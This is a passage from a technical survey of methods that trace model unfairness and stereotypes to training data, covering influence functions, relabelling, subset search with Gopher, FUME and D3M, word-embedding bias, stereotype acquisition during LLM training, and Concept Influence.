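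On Adult, by contrast, Sattigeri and colleagues reduced a similar gap to 0.01. Their method targets the parity gap directly, while IFFair tries to even out the groups' losses, which depend on errors rather than approval rates. IFFair therefore had a larger effect on error rates than on approval rates. The average odds gap on Adult fell from 0.202 to 0.142, and in six of the seven datasets it shrank by a larger share than the parity gap did.

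A much simpler method gives more weight to records with a rare combination of group and label, and uses no influence estimates. It had the best result in 10 of 28 fairness comparisons on the neural network, against 14 for IFFair. But it often lowered accuracy more, for example from 90.6% to 77.1% on LSAC.

#### Accuracy and overcorrection

Qiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between a training record's effect on fairness and its effect on accuracy, so removing the records that make a model unfair may not make it more accurate. When they retrained a linear model on Adult, leaving out one record at a time, the effects on the parity gap and on the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.11. About half of the records widened the gap, so there was no small set of harmful records to remove.

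Removing many records can also overcorrect. If a bank with a gap of 0.20 removes records with a total estimated influence of −0.30, it should expect a gap of 0.10 in the other group's favour. Qiao and colleagues therefore adjust each record's weight by an amount that depends on its influence. They also require that the estimated gap not pass zero and that the estimated loss on the validation data not rise. In their tests, this reweighting made models fairer than all-or-nothing removal and usually preserved more accuracy.

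Machine unlearning is another way to apply such a repair to a finished model. In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues tested it on the Adult dataset. Switching a person's recorded gender changed the prediction by an average of 0.0195 before unlearning and 0.0005 afterwards, while accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.9%.

### Changing a record instead of removing it

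If a prejudiced officer recorded a good borrower as a default, the bank would rather correct the record than lose it. Yao and Liu estimate what would follow from such a change by removing the original record and adding an altered version in the same calculation:

change in F ≈ (1/n) ∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓ(original record) − ∇ℓ(altered record))

The borrower with a standardised income of 1.5 and a predicted probability of 0.6 has a slope of −0.6 for the income weight with her original label, "repaid", and would have a slope of +0.9 with the label "defaulted". Removing her record takes away a slope of −0.6. Relabelling it takes away −0.6 − 0.9 = −1.5, which is two and a half times as much.

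The contrast is greater for records that the model fits well. If the model gave her a 0.99 chance of repaying, removal would take away only −0.015, but relabelling would still change the slope by −1.5, because in logistic regression the effect of a label change on the gradient doesn't depend on p. A wrong label that the model has learned to fit can therefore look harmless if an analyst tests removing the record but important if they test correcting the label.

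Changing a record's group or features is harder, because its other entries would probably have been different too. Yao and Liu train a generator to turn the features of people in one group into plausible features of people in the other, while changing them as little as possible. With face images, the same approach can make a young person look old. The altered record is then labeled with the original model's prediction, so any bias in that model can carry over to the new label. Yao and Liu say that these are rough approximations and not causal inference.

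They tested the method on artificial data, COMPAS, Adult and CelebA. In each case they replaced the records with the highest estimated influence and retrained the model ten times. All three of their fairness metrics improved significantly. Changing labels worked well on the real datasets but not on the artificial one, whose labels were all correct. It became more effective there after they added label errors. This suggests but doesn't prove that wrong or prejudiced labels contribute to unfairness in the real data.

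In two more direct tests, Yao and Liu introduced the cause of the bias themselves. In the first, they flipped labels in the Adult dataset at different rates for different groups. The records with the highest influence for a label change included far more flipped ones than a random selection would. In the second, they added many extra copies of high-earning men's records. The records with the highest influence for a change of group were then almost all men's, as expected if the surplus of men caused the larger gap. In practice, though, generating altered records can take a lot of computation, and there is no simple rule for how many to replace.

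#### How few labels can change a decision

A rejected applicant may care less about the gap between groups than about whether a few wrong labels decided her own case. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, published in February, search for the smallest set of label changes that would reverse the prediction for one person:

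1. Rank the training labels by how much each would contribute to the person's prediction in a linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels.
2. Rank the training records by how closely they resemble the person inside the network, meaning how many of the same units they switch on and off.
3. Average the two rankings, change the top label, retrain the network and check the prediction.
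4. If the prediction is the same, change more labels, up to a fixed limit.

Rules set in advance restrict which labels may change, for example to people from the same protected group.

On three small datasets, they allowed one label to change. They tried every permitted change and found that the prediction could be reversed for 65 of 313 people. Their method found 61 of these cases. On four larger datasets, they allowed at most 0.1% of the labels to change and tested 200 people from each.

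| Data | Predictions reversed by the ranked changes | Predictions reversed by random changes |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 13.5% | 5% |
| Default, missed credit payments | 9% | 2.5% |
| Bank, subscribing to a product | 12% | 4.5% |
| Adult, high income | 22% | 7.5% |

The random changes are an important control because repeatedly retraining a network can change a borderline prediction for reasons unrelated to the chosen labels. The ranked changes reversed two to four times as many predictions as the random ones, so the ranking finds labels that affect predictions.

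Kim and colleagues found influence functions too slow to use for the ranking. On one of the small datasets, the four versions they tried took from just under an hour to about 70 hours per person.

Reversing a prediction by changing labels does not show that the labels were wrong, because changing a correct label from a similar borrower could also turn a rejection into an approval. The bank would have to check the original loan files to find out whether those borrowers really defaulted.

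## Searching for the subset responsible for a bias

Fairness influence estimates what would happen if the bank removed a particular subset, but the bank still has to decide which subsets to examine. It can test 20 branches one at a time. If the harmful records are spread over several branches, there are too many possible subsets to test. Even 100 records contain about 17 trillion sets of 10. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) calculates that checking them all at a millionth of a second each would take roughly 200 days, and that sets of 11 would take about 4.5 years.

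### Why the highest scores can miss the most influential set

The usual shortcut is to score every record once and take the k records with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this greedy approach can fail even in linear regression with exact scores for individual records.

Suppose a regression predicts y as a slope times x and trains on four records: A (x = 1, y = 4), B and C (both x = 2, y = 2.75) and D (x = 1, y = −5). The fitted slope is 1. For each record, let w be x times the error y − x, and let c be x², the record's contribution to the curvature. Removing a set of records lowers the slope by exactly

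(sum of w over the removed records) / (sum of c over the remaining records)

| Record | w | c | Fall in slope if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| D | −6 | 1 | −0.67 |

A greedy search for the two records whose removal most lowers the slope picks A and one of the twins, B or C. Removing that pair lowers the slope by 4.5/5 = 0.9, while removing both twins lowers it by 3/2 = 1.5. Removing only one twin has little effect because the other keeps the slope from falling much.

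Hu and colleagues call this amplification. For the twins, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. Amplification also explains why adding up the effects of single removals underestimated the effect of removing all five farmers who repaid. They also describe cancellation, in which two records each have a large effect alone but partly offset each other, so removing both changes the model less than removing one.

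An adaptive search removes the top record, refits the model, rescores the remaining records and repeats. It can avoid cancellation because the second record's score turns negative once the first is removed. In Hu and colleagues' tests on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, the adaptive search found subsets with a larger average effect than one-pass scoring did at every subset size tested. But it has to refit the model after each removal, and it can't undo an early mistake. In the four-record example, it still removes A first and ends with a fall of 0.9.

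Konrad and Kuschnig found an exact method for regressions in which only one coefficient matters:

1. Set a number η to zero.
2. Give each record the score w + ηc and take the k highest.
3. Set η to the fall in the coefficient from removing those k records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen set stops changing.

In the example, the first round picks A and B, so η becomes 0.9. The scores are then 3.9 for A and 5.1 for each twin, so the second round picks B and C, and η becomes 1.5. The third round picks the same pair, so the search ends. On a million records, finding the best 100,000 to remove took less than a fifth of a second.

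Konrad and Kuschnig compared greedy selection with the exact answers on real data from seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). Greedy selection often came close to the largest possible effect but chose different records. In a trial from Mongolia, one early choice led it to a set with a much smaller effect, and the shortfall grew as it removed more records. A bank that relied on a greedy search might therefore get a good idea of how fragile its approval gap is but identify the wrong borrowers as its source.

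The exact method doesn't extend to an approval gap that depends on many parameters through a non-linear model, so searches for biased data still rely on heuristics. Even if the bank found the 500 most influential records, it still wouldn't know what they have in common.

### Gopher: searching through descriptions

*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, a system that considers only subsets with a short description, such as "women under 45". This restriction makes the search much smaller. It also suits the errors that cause bias, since faults in data collection tend to affect whole categories of people.

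Gopher measures a subset's causal responsibility as the share of the bias that disappears when the model trains without it:

responsibility of S = (F(θ(D)) − F(θ(D∖S))) / F(θ(D))

If removing a branch narrows the bank's gap from 0.20 to 0.14, the branch has a responsibility of 0.06/0.20 = 0.3. A negative responsibility means removing the subset widens the gap. Pradhan and colleagues call a subset a root cause if removing it narrows the gap without reversing it. "Cause" here refers to the effect of that removal, so a root cause may consist entirely of accurate records.

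A pattern is a list of conditions joined by "and", and its support is the share of training records that meet all of them. Gopher ranks patterns by responsibility divided by support. A pattern that covers 5% of the records and accounts for 30% of the gap scores 6, while one that covers 30% and accounts for 60% scores only 2. Without this division, very large subsets would tend to come out on top. The search goes from broad patterns to narrow ones:

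1. List every pattern with a single condition, such as "age 45 or over", after sorting numerical values into ranges.
2. Discard patterns below a minimum support, which was 5% in the main experiments.
3. Merge pairs of patterns that differ in only one condition. Keep the merged pattern if it has enough support and more responsibility than either of the two it came from.
4. Continue with longer patterns until no new ones survive.
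5. Rank the survivors, skipping any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked pattern.

Gopher estimates each candidate's responsibility with second-order influence functions. Pradhan and colleagues checked Gopher's highest-ranked patterns by retraining the model. On a dataset of 1,000 people, a search with up to three conditions took less than two seconds, and one with up to six took about 25 minutes.

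The rules that make the search fast also limit what it can find. Ten farmers among 10,000 borrowers are far below the 5% minimum, so the search would miss them. Patterns can combine conditions only with "and", so a single pattern could cover the two prejudiced branches that have to be removed together only if their records shared some other feature.

#### What it found

The German credit dataset describes 1,000 bank account holders and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. A logistic regression trained on it favoured people aged 45 or over. Gopher's top pattern, women aged 45 or over, covered 5% of the training records, and retraining without them reduced the statistical parity gap by 55.2%. Men aged 45 or over who had duly paid back all their credits made up 6.25% of the records, and removing them instead reduced the gap by 35.8%. Removing a third pattern reduced it by 14.8%. The three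 reductions total more than 100%, another sign that the effects of separate removals don't simply add.

Most of the older people in these subsets had good-risk labels, so removing them weakened the link between age and good credit. Pradhan and colleagues suggest checking such records for errors.

Gopher did less well on a neural network trained on the Adult dataset to predict high incomes. Removing the records that matched its top pattern, 7.9% of the total, reduced the gap between men and women by 12%. Removing those that matched the next pattern, divorced or separated women aged 45 or over, reduced it by 11%. The second-order estimates were far below the effects measured by retraining, so the search quite possibly discarded better patterns.

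A simpler method sometimes did as well as Gopher. Pradhan and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the influence scores of individual records and used its branches to describe subsets of the data. On records of people stopped by New York police, where the model predicted who would be frisked, removing the tree's best subset, 13.2% of the data, cut the racial gap by 27%. Removing Gopher's best subset, 16.9% of the data, cut it by 25.6%. On the German data, Gopher's top pattern was clearly better than those from one version of the tree, but another version produced patterns similar to Gopher's.

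#### The household-income fault in Adult

Part of the gender gap in the Adult dataset comes from how the dataset records income. For married people, it lists household income, so a married man with a modest salary can appear as a high earner because of his wife's earnings. Because the dataset contains more married men than married women, this error mostly raises men's recorded incomes. A model trained on the data then learns to associate being a married man with a high income.

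This gives researchers a rare chance to test a tracing method against a known fault. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, almost eliminates the gap. Yet this pattern was not among Gopher's top results, which Pradhan and colleagues attribute to a low ranking score. But if the retrained figures apply to the same neural network, the pattern's score should have been about 1/0.47 = 2.1, compared with 0.12/0.079 = 1.5 for the top pattern. The omission is therefore more likely due to the underestimated influences than to the pattern's size.

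The fault also affects how to interpret other results on Adult, one of the most common datasets in fairness research. A method that narrows the gender gap on Adult may partly be compensating for a recording error.

#### Updating records instead of removing them

Gopher can also search for a change to a pattern's records that would reduce the bias. It applies the same change, such as a different marital status, to every record in the pattern and adjusts it step by step to lower the bias, keeping every value within its permitted range. To guide the search, it estimates the model's new parameters from a single step of gradient descent.

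| Data and records changed | Gap removed by deleting | Gap removed by updating |
|---|---|---|
| German: women aged 45 or over, changed to men under 45 | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Adult: divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over, changed to married | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Police stops: white people who seemed to be studying a potential victim but were not frisked, changed so that they did not | 8.2% | 13.7% |

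Updating the records keeps them in the training set and shows through which columns they affect the gap. But a bank could not correct its files by changing older women into younger men. For never-married women, another group in Adult, deletion removed 19.1% of the gap, while the best update removed only 0.6%.

### From Gopher to random forests

Gopher needs gradients, so it can't handle random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) introduced a successor, FUME, that can. FUME searches through descriptions in much the same way, but estimates each subset's effect by removing its records from a special kind of forest. The forest stores enough information to rebuild only the parts of each tree that a deletion affects, and its designers showed that the result is equivalent to retraining. FUME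 therefore avoids the poor influence estimates that limited Gopher on neural networks.

The table shows the top pattern for each dataset among those covering 5% to 15% of the records. The gap is between age groups for German, between men and women for the two income datasets, and between racial groups for the other two.

| Data | Top pattern | Share of records | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% |
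| Adult | men with bachelor's degrees | 11.7% | 51.9% |
| Police stops | women | 6.5% | 100% |
| Medical spending | cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 80.8% |
| Californian incomes | private-sector employees who work overtime | 14.7% | 27.3% |

These percentages are much higher than Gopher's, but they don't identify a single source of bias. In the German data, the top five patterns had quite different descriptions, and removing the people who matched any one of them eliminated at least 89.9% of the gap. With only 1,000 people, the measured gap may be so unstable that removing any of many different groups of 50 would nearly close it. Retraining without random subsets of the same size, over several seeds, would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

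Different subsets also ranked highest under different fairness metrics. In the medical data, four of the top five patterns were variations on having a cancer diagnosis. Larger datasets needed larger subsets. For the 139,833 Californians, FUME found patterns that removed around 70% of the gap only when the patterns were allowed to cover more than 30% of the records. Searching subsets that large is also harder, and even the search between 5% and 15% of the records took almost two and a half hours, compared with about two minutes for the German data.

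### D3M: removing examples one by one

Photographs rarely come with columns such as age or occupation from which to build descriptions. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, therefore search for individual training examples that lower a model's worst-group accuracy. They start with TRAK, which estimates how much each training example helps or harms a prediction, and then proceed in four steps:

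1. For each training example, average its TRAK scores over the validation examples in each group. A positive average means that the example helps the model classify that group correctly.
2. Combine the group averages into one alignment score, giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly.
3. Remove every training example with a negative alignment score.
4. Retrain the model on the rest.

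The alignment score of training example i is

Aᵢ = the sum over groups g of exp(loss of g) × τ(g)ᵢ, divided by the sum over groups of exp(loss of g)

where τ(g)ᵢ is the example's average TRAK score for group g. Suppose the model has a loss of 1.5 on one group and 0.2 on another, which gives them weights of 0.79 and 0.21. A training example that scores −0.3 for the first group and +0.5 for the second has an alignment score of about −0.13, so D3M removes it. A plain average would be +0.1 and would keep it.

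D3M needs group labels only for the validation set, and a version called Auto-D3M works without any. Auto-D3M assumes that the model's predictions for a neglected group depend on different training examples than its predictions for everyone else. For each class, it therefore takes each validation example's list of TRAK scores and finds the direction in which these lists vary most. It then splits the validation examples along that direction, placing 35% of them in the group with lower performance, and runs D3M with this split in place of real group labels.

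Jain and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks with known shortcuts. In CelebA-Age, the model classifies the person in a photograph as young or old, and the training set contains too many young women and old men. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task in which gender is the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, which correlates with the type of bird. In MultiNLI, it is words such as "not", which correlate with two sentences contradicting each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Balanced batches draw equally from every group, while balancing by discarding removes examples until all groups are the same size.

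| Task | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Balanced batches | Balancing by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |

D3M did at least as well as both kinds of balancing on every task, although balancing requires a group label for every training example. On CelebA-Age, balancing by discarding removes 30,000 of the 50,000 training images, whereas D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. That is a fifth of the data, so the model's weakness didn't come from just a few images. Balanced batches matched D3M's accuracy on this task without permanently removing any images, which makes them a strong alternative when group labels are available.

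The results for Auto-D3M are more surprising because it had no group labels. However, it was not fully automatic on MultiNLI, where Jain and colleagues inspected several directions of variation and chose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without. TRAK also takes a lot of computation, because they typically average its scores over 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

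They then tried Auto-D3M on ImageNet, where nobody had labelled the groups. It separated pictures of tench, a kind of fish, by whether they included a person, and pictures of cauliflower by whether the cauliflower was yellow or white. Removing the flagged examples raised worst-group accuracy for the four classes they tried to repair, with little effect on overall accuracy. But each class had only 50 test images, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

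### Descriptions or lists

A description can help the bank find a cause, but it usually includes some harmless records and misses some harmful ones. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of this imprecision on CelebA-Age, using the photographs' other labels to describe the images D3M had flagged. The worst categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Removing every image in the five worst categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, over half of the improvement achieved when D3M chose the images individually, which raised it to 75.6%. Many of the most harmful images had wrong labels, which probably explains why removing these categories helped.

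Lists of top-scoring examples are harder to learn from, partly because the most influential examples are often very similar to one another, as Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) note in *DIVINE*. Their method adds examples one at a time, balancing each one's influence against its similarity to those already chosen. It can use influence on unfairness instead of influence on loss. In a small test with one planted bad record, that record had the most influence on unfairness, while the record with the most influence on loss was a correctly classified outlier. A varied list is useful for inspection but not necessarily the best one for deletion, because near-duplicates can matter most in combination, as the twins B and C did.

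The methods also differ in what they require an analyst to know about people's group membership.

| | Gopher and FUME | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | tables | photographs and text | photographs and text |
| Output | short descriptions | individual examples | individual examples |
| Target | gap between two groups | worst-group accuracy | worst-group accuracy |
| Group labels for evaluation data | needed | needed | not needed |
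| Group labels for training data | needed only for patterns that mention the group | not needed | not needed |

Gopher or FUME is the natural starting point for the bank, because its records already have columns and it wants to explain a gap in approval rates. With either one, the bank can search for patterns in branch, income or occupation without knowing the ethnicity of the borrowers in its training records. Auto-D3M could split applicants into groups without any group labels, but someone would have to work out whether the split corresponds to ethnicity, age or something with no bearing on fairness.

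## Tracing stereotypes in language models to their training text

Unlike the bank's records, text has no columns to search and no labels to check against a file, and a stereotype can build up from thousands of accurate articles. Brunet and colleagues studied this problem in word embeddings, which represent each word in a vocabulary as a list of numbers, called its vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Embeddings are much simpler than today's language models, but it is practical to retrain them many times, so they provide some of the best evidence that a stereotype can have identifiable sources.

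### From a word association to individual articles

Brunet and colleagues measured stereotypes with the Word Embedding Association Test, which uses four lists of eight words each. The science list includes "physics" and "astronomy", the arts list "poetry" and "dance", the male list "he" and "son", and the female list "she" and "daughter". The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

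1. For each science and arts word, subtract its average similarity to the female words from its average similarity to the male words.
2. Average these differences over the science words, and subtract their average over the arts words.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the differences across all the science and arts words.

Suppose there are only two science words, with differences of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words, with differences of −0.02 and −0.06. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, which are 0.12 apart. Dividing 0.12 by the standard deviation of all four differences, 0.073, gives an effect size of 1.64. With the full lists, the effect size cannot exceed about 1.94. Embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles had an average effect size of 1.14, so they linked science with men and the arts with women.

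The differential bias of an article is its contribution to this score:

differential bias = effect size with all articles − effect size without this article

Brunet and colleagues could not retrain 1.4 million times, leaving out a different article each time, so they adapted influence functions to GloVe, a widely used embedding method. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts. Subtracting an article's counts is easy, but estimating how the vectors would then change is harder. The model trained on the *Times* articles had a vocabulary of 213,687 words, each with two 200-number vectors and two constants. The full Hessian for these roughly 86 million parameters was far too large to invert.

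They simplified the estimate by treating everything except one vector per word as fixed. The loss for each word then depends only on that word's vector, so the Hessian splits into separate 200 × 200 blocks. To score an article, they updated the vectors of the test words it contained (at most 32) and recalculated the effect size.

#### Checking the estimates by retraining

Variation between random seeds would have hidden the effect of removing a single article. The effect size had a standard deviation of 0.124 between seeds, and even the most influential article changed it by only about half a percent. Brunet and colleagues therefore removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles. They averaged their estimates over ten embeddings with different seeds, then trained five new embeddings without each set.

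They did this for the *Times* and for a simplified version of Wikipedia, using both the gender test and a harmless one about musical instruments and weapons. The estimated and actual effect sizes agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in all four combinations of text and test. When a removal reversed an association, the estimates were too small but still ranked the sets correctly. Removal changed the effect size significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their estimated influence, compared with two of the 36 random sets, about as many as chance would produce.

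Removing the 10,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to the stereotype in GloVe also weakened it in word2vec, an embedding method that Brunet and colleagues had not used to select the articles. The effect size in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The removed articles made up less than 1% of the collection, and removing them did not significantly change how well word2vec solved word analogies.

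A simpler method, based on how removing an article changes the word counts, found articles with much less influence. Removing its ten highest-ranked Wikipedia articles lowered GloVe's effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten ranked highest by the influence estimates.

#### What the influential articles said

Most of the top *Times* articles had an obvious connection to the stereotype. "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which named very few women, strengthened it, as did several obituaries of male astronomers. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. An editor would have had nothing to correct in these articles, whereas a bank could correct wrongly recorded defaults. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for those words would have missed them.

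The list also revealed a weakness in the test. Many of the top articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their word lists. Removing articles changes the vectors of rare words most, and a few large changes can shift the average. This helps explain why removing just 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the association. Those articles had a large effect on the score, but they didn't necessarily contain most of the newspaper's stereotypes about women and science.

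### When language models acquire stereotypes

A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so researchers can test it for stereotypes by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that Italy is known for being full of "lazy" people, and the second says "diligent" people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

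Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this score through more than 780 checkpoints. They used CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,677 sentence pairs covering ten types of bias, and StereoSet, which has 2,106 examples covering four. They could track the score throughout training because the developers of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, had released intermediate checkpoints.

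The models acquired stereotypes very early. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the scores rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The scores then remained fairly stable through the rest of pre-training, through a shorter stage of training on other data, and through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. In a separate early-training run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 55.9% within 10,000 steps. Larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B also acquired their biases early.

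#### The link to word co-occurrence

The scores rose at about the same time as the models learned to predict text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that both depend on learning which words tend to occur together. To test this, they measured word associations in samples of the models' own training text:

association of u and v = log₂ (P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)))

P(u, v) reflects how often v occurs within 40 words of u, while P(u) and P(v) are the words' separate frequencies. Suppose the ratio P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v)) is 8 for "Italy" and "lazy", and 4 for "Italy" and "diligent". The associations are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, 3 and 2, so the stereotypical association is stronger by 1.

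Yahia and colleagues checked whether the models leaned more towards the stereotype in examples where the training text favoured it more, after accounting for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no such correlation. From training step 2,000 onwards, it was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and it held for most of the individual bias types. The correlation doesn't prove that deleting the passages in which "Italy" and "lazy" occur together would remove the model's preference, but it is consistent with the word-embedding results, where removing articles and the co-occurrences they contained changed the association.

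#### What post-training left in place

Post-training had small and inconsistent effects. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. Yahia and colleagues measured this preference here as the average difference in log-probability between the two sentences.

They also added noise to these three models' representations of the word for the group, such as "Italy", to disrupt each model's usual preference. Then they restored the original activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, at one word and one layer at a time to see where the preference came back. Activations copied from the model before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own did, and copying in the other direction also worked. The stereotypes therefore seem to depend on much the same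 internal representations before and after post-training, so a search of only the post-training data would probably miss most of their source.

These tests measure which sentences a model assigns higher probability, and post-training may still change its responses to users. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a question-answering test of bias, but the smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick particular answer letters regardless of the question. This can bring a bias score close to zero even when the model is biased.

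### Why it is hard to blame a single source

If a model acquires stereotypes during pre-training, an obvious next step is to retrain it without a suspicious source, such as the discussion site Reddit. To interpret the result, a developer needs to know how much stereotype scores vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters, trained on the same text with different random seeds.

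| Score | Test examples | Lowest seed | Highest seed | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1,677 | 48.84% | 52.77% | 3.94 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 56.88% | 61.25% | 4.38 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 45.83% | 65.28% | 19.44 |
| StereoSet, overall | 2,106 | 56.55% | 59.50% | 2.94 |
| StereoSet, gender | 255 | 62.75% | 67.45% | 4.71 |

The overall scores were fairly stable, but the score for physical appearance ranged from a slight preference against stereotypes to a clear preference for them. Much of this range is due to the small number of pairs, since 19.44 points is a difference of only 14 pairs out of 72. Choosing the seed with the least biased score would not be a reliable remedy, because the seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

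Yahia and colleagues then compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different data recipe. Several recipes left out part of Dolma 1.7, a large public collection of text. One part of Dolma 1.7 is Flan, a set of tasks written as instructions.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| All of Dolma 1.7 | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| Without Reddit | 56.29% | 60.40% |
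| Without Flan | 55.28% | 61.40% |
| Without code | 57.07% | 61.59% |
| Without mathematics and code | 56.47% | 61.59% |

None of the removals changed an overall score by as much as one point, and every new score was within the 95% confidence interval for the full collection. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores towards 50% on both benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that Reddit made the model sexist. The same removal moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Each recipe also had only one training run, and gender scores in the Pythia models varied by more than four points between seeds.

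All four removals raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance and the StereoSet score for religion. Only one model was trained on the full collection, and it may have scored low by chance, which would make every removal look harmful. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Reddit, Flan and code all reduced the same stereotypes, which is unlikely.

Mixing two collections also produced irregular results. Yahia and colleagues combined Dolma 1.7 with DCLM-Baseline, a collection of filtered web pages.

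| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

The CrowS-Pairs score rose steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, but the StereoSet score peaked at 75%, above the scores for both pure collections. Some of this pattern may be chance. The overall scores of the ten Pythia models had standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. If the larger models vary as much, two runs on identical data would often differ by up to 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.3 on StereoSet. The difference between 75% and 100% on StereoSet is only 1.57 points.

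Filtering had inconsistent effects too. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web collection, Falcon+CC, but lowered it by 1.85 for DCLM-Baseline. Even without seed noise, the effect of a source or filter on bias may depend on the rest of the training text.

A stereotype is even less likely to come from a single source when many sources repeat the same word associations. A model trained without one of them can still learn the associations from the others, as with the bank's two prejudiced branches. All 25 models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so leaving out Reddit meant using more text from the other sources, and the comparison shows the effect of replacing Reddit with that text. A source can also contain documents with opposite effects. The *Times* published both articles that strengthened the link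 between men and science and articles that weakened it. Brunet and colleagues nearly eliminated the association in word2vec by picking out individual articles, which removing a whole source might not have done.

Convincing evidence that one source makes a model more stereotyped would require training each recipe with several seeds and finding consistent results on more than one benchmark. With a standard deviation of 1.21 points, detecting a one-point change in the CrowS-Pairs score would take about 23 training runs with the source and 23 without it.

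### Searching for a concept instead of a sentence

Few developers can pre-train a large model 46 times, so most need to estimate the influence of individual passages instead. EK-FAC influence functions and TrackStar can search the training text of models with billions of parameters, but someone must first choose a test sentence, and the results tend to favour passages that share its wording.

This happens because a sentence's loss is the sum of the losses on its words, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. In a sentence about a nurse finishing her shift, only a word or two may reflect a gender stereotype. Most of the gradient concerns hospitals, shifts and ordinary grammar, so training passages about those topics can score highly. When two sentences differ in one word, using the difference between their log-probabilities reduces the problem, because the terms for the words before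 that word cancel.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, published in February, replace the test sentence's loss with a direction inside the model. At a given layer, the model represents a text as a list of activations, a. Researchers can often find a direction v along which the activations differ between texts that express some trait and texts that don't, for example by training a simple linear classifier to separate them. The quantity to explain then becomes

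F(θ) = v · a(x)

which measures how strongly the test text x activates the concept. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, and Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC for the inverse Hessian. If a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), for instance, F is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The wording of x still matters because it determines how the activations respond to changes in the parameters, but the formula no longer rewards a training passage for making each word of x more likely.

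Kowal and colleagues examined, as one example, a model's violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. They grouped the training data by theme and calculated each theme's influence. Ordinary influence functions highlighted legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", highlighted themes such as historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

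#### Cheaper approximations

Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and making a few further simplifications leads to two much faster scores:

projection difference = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

vector filter = v · activations for the training answer

The projection difference compares each training answer with what the model would already have generated, so it should rank an example low if training on it would change little. The vector filter skips that comparison, so it doesn't require generating an answer to every training prompt. The times below are for scoring 1,000 examples and exclude preparing the inverse Hessian.

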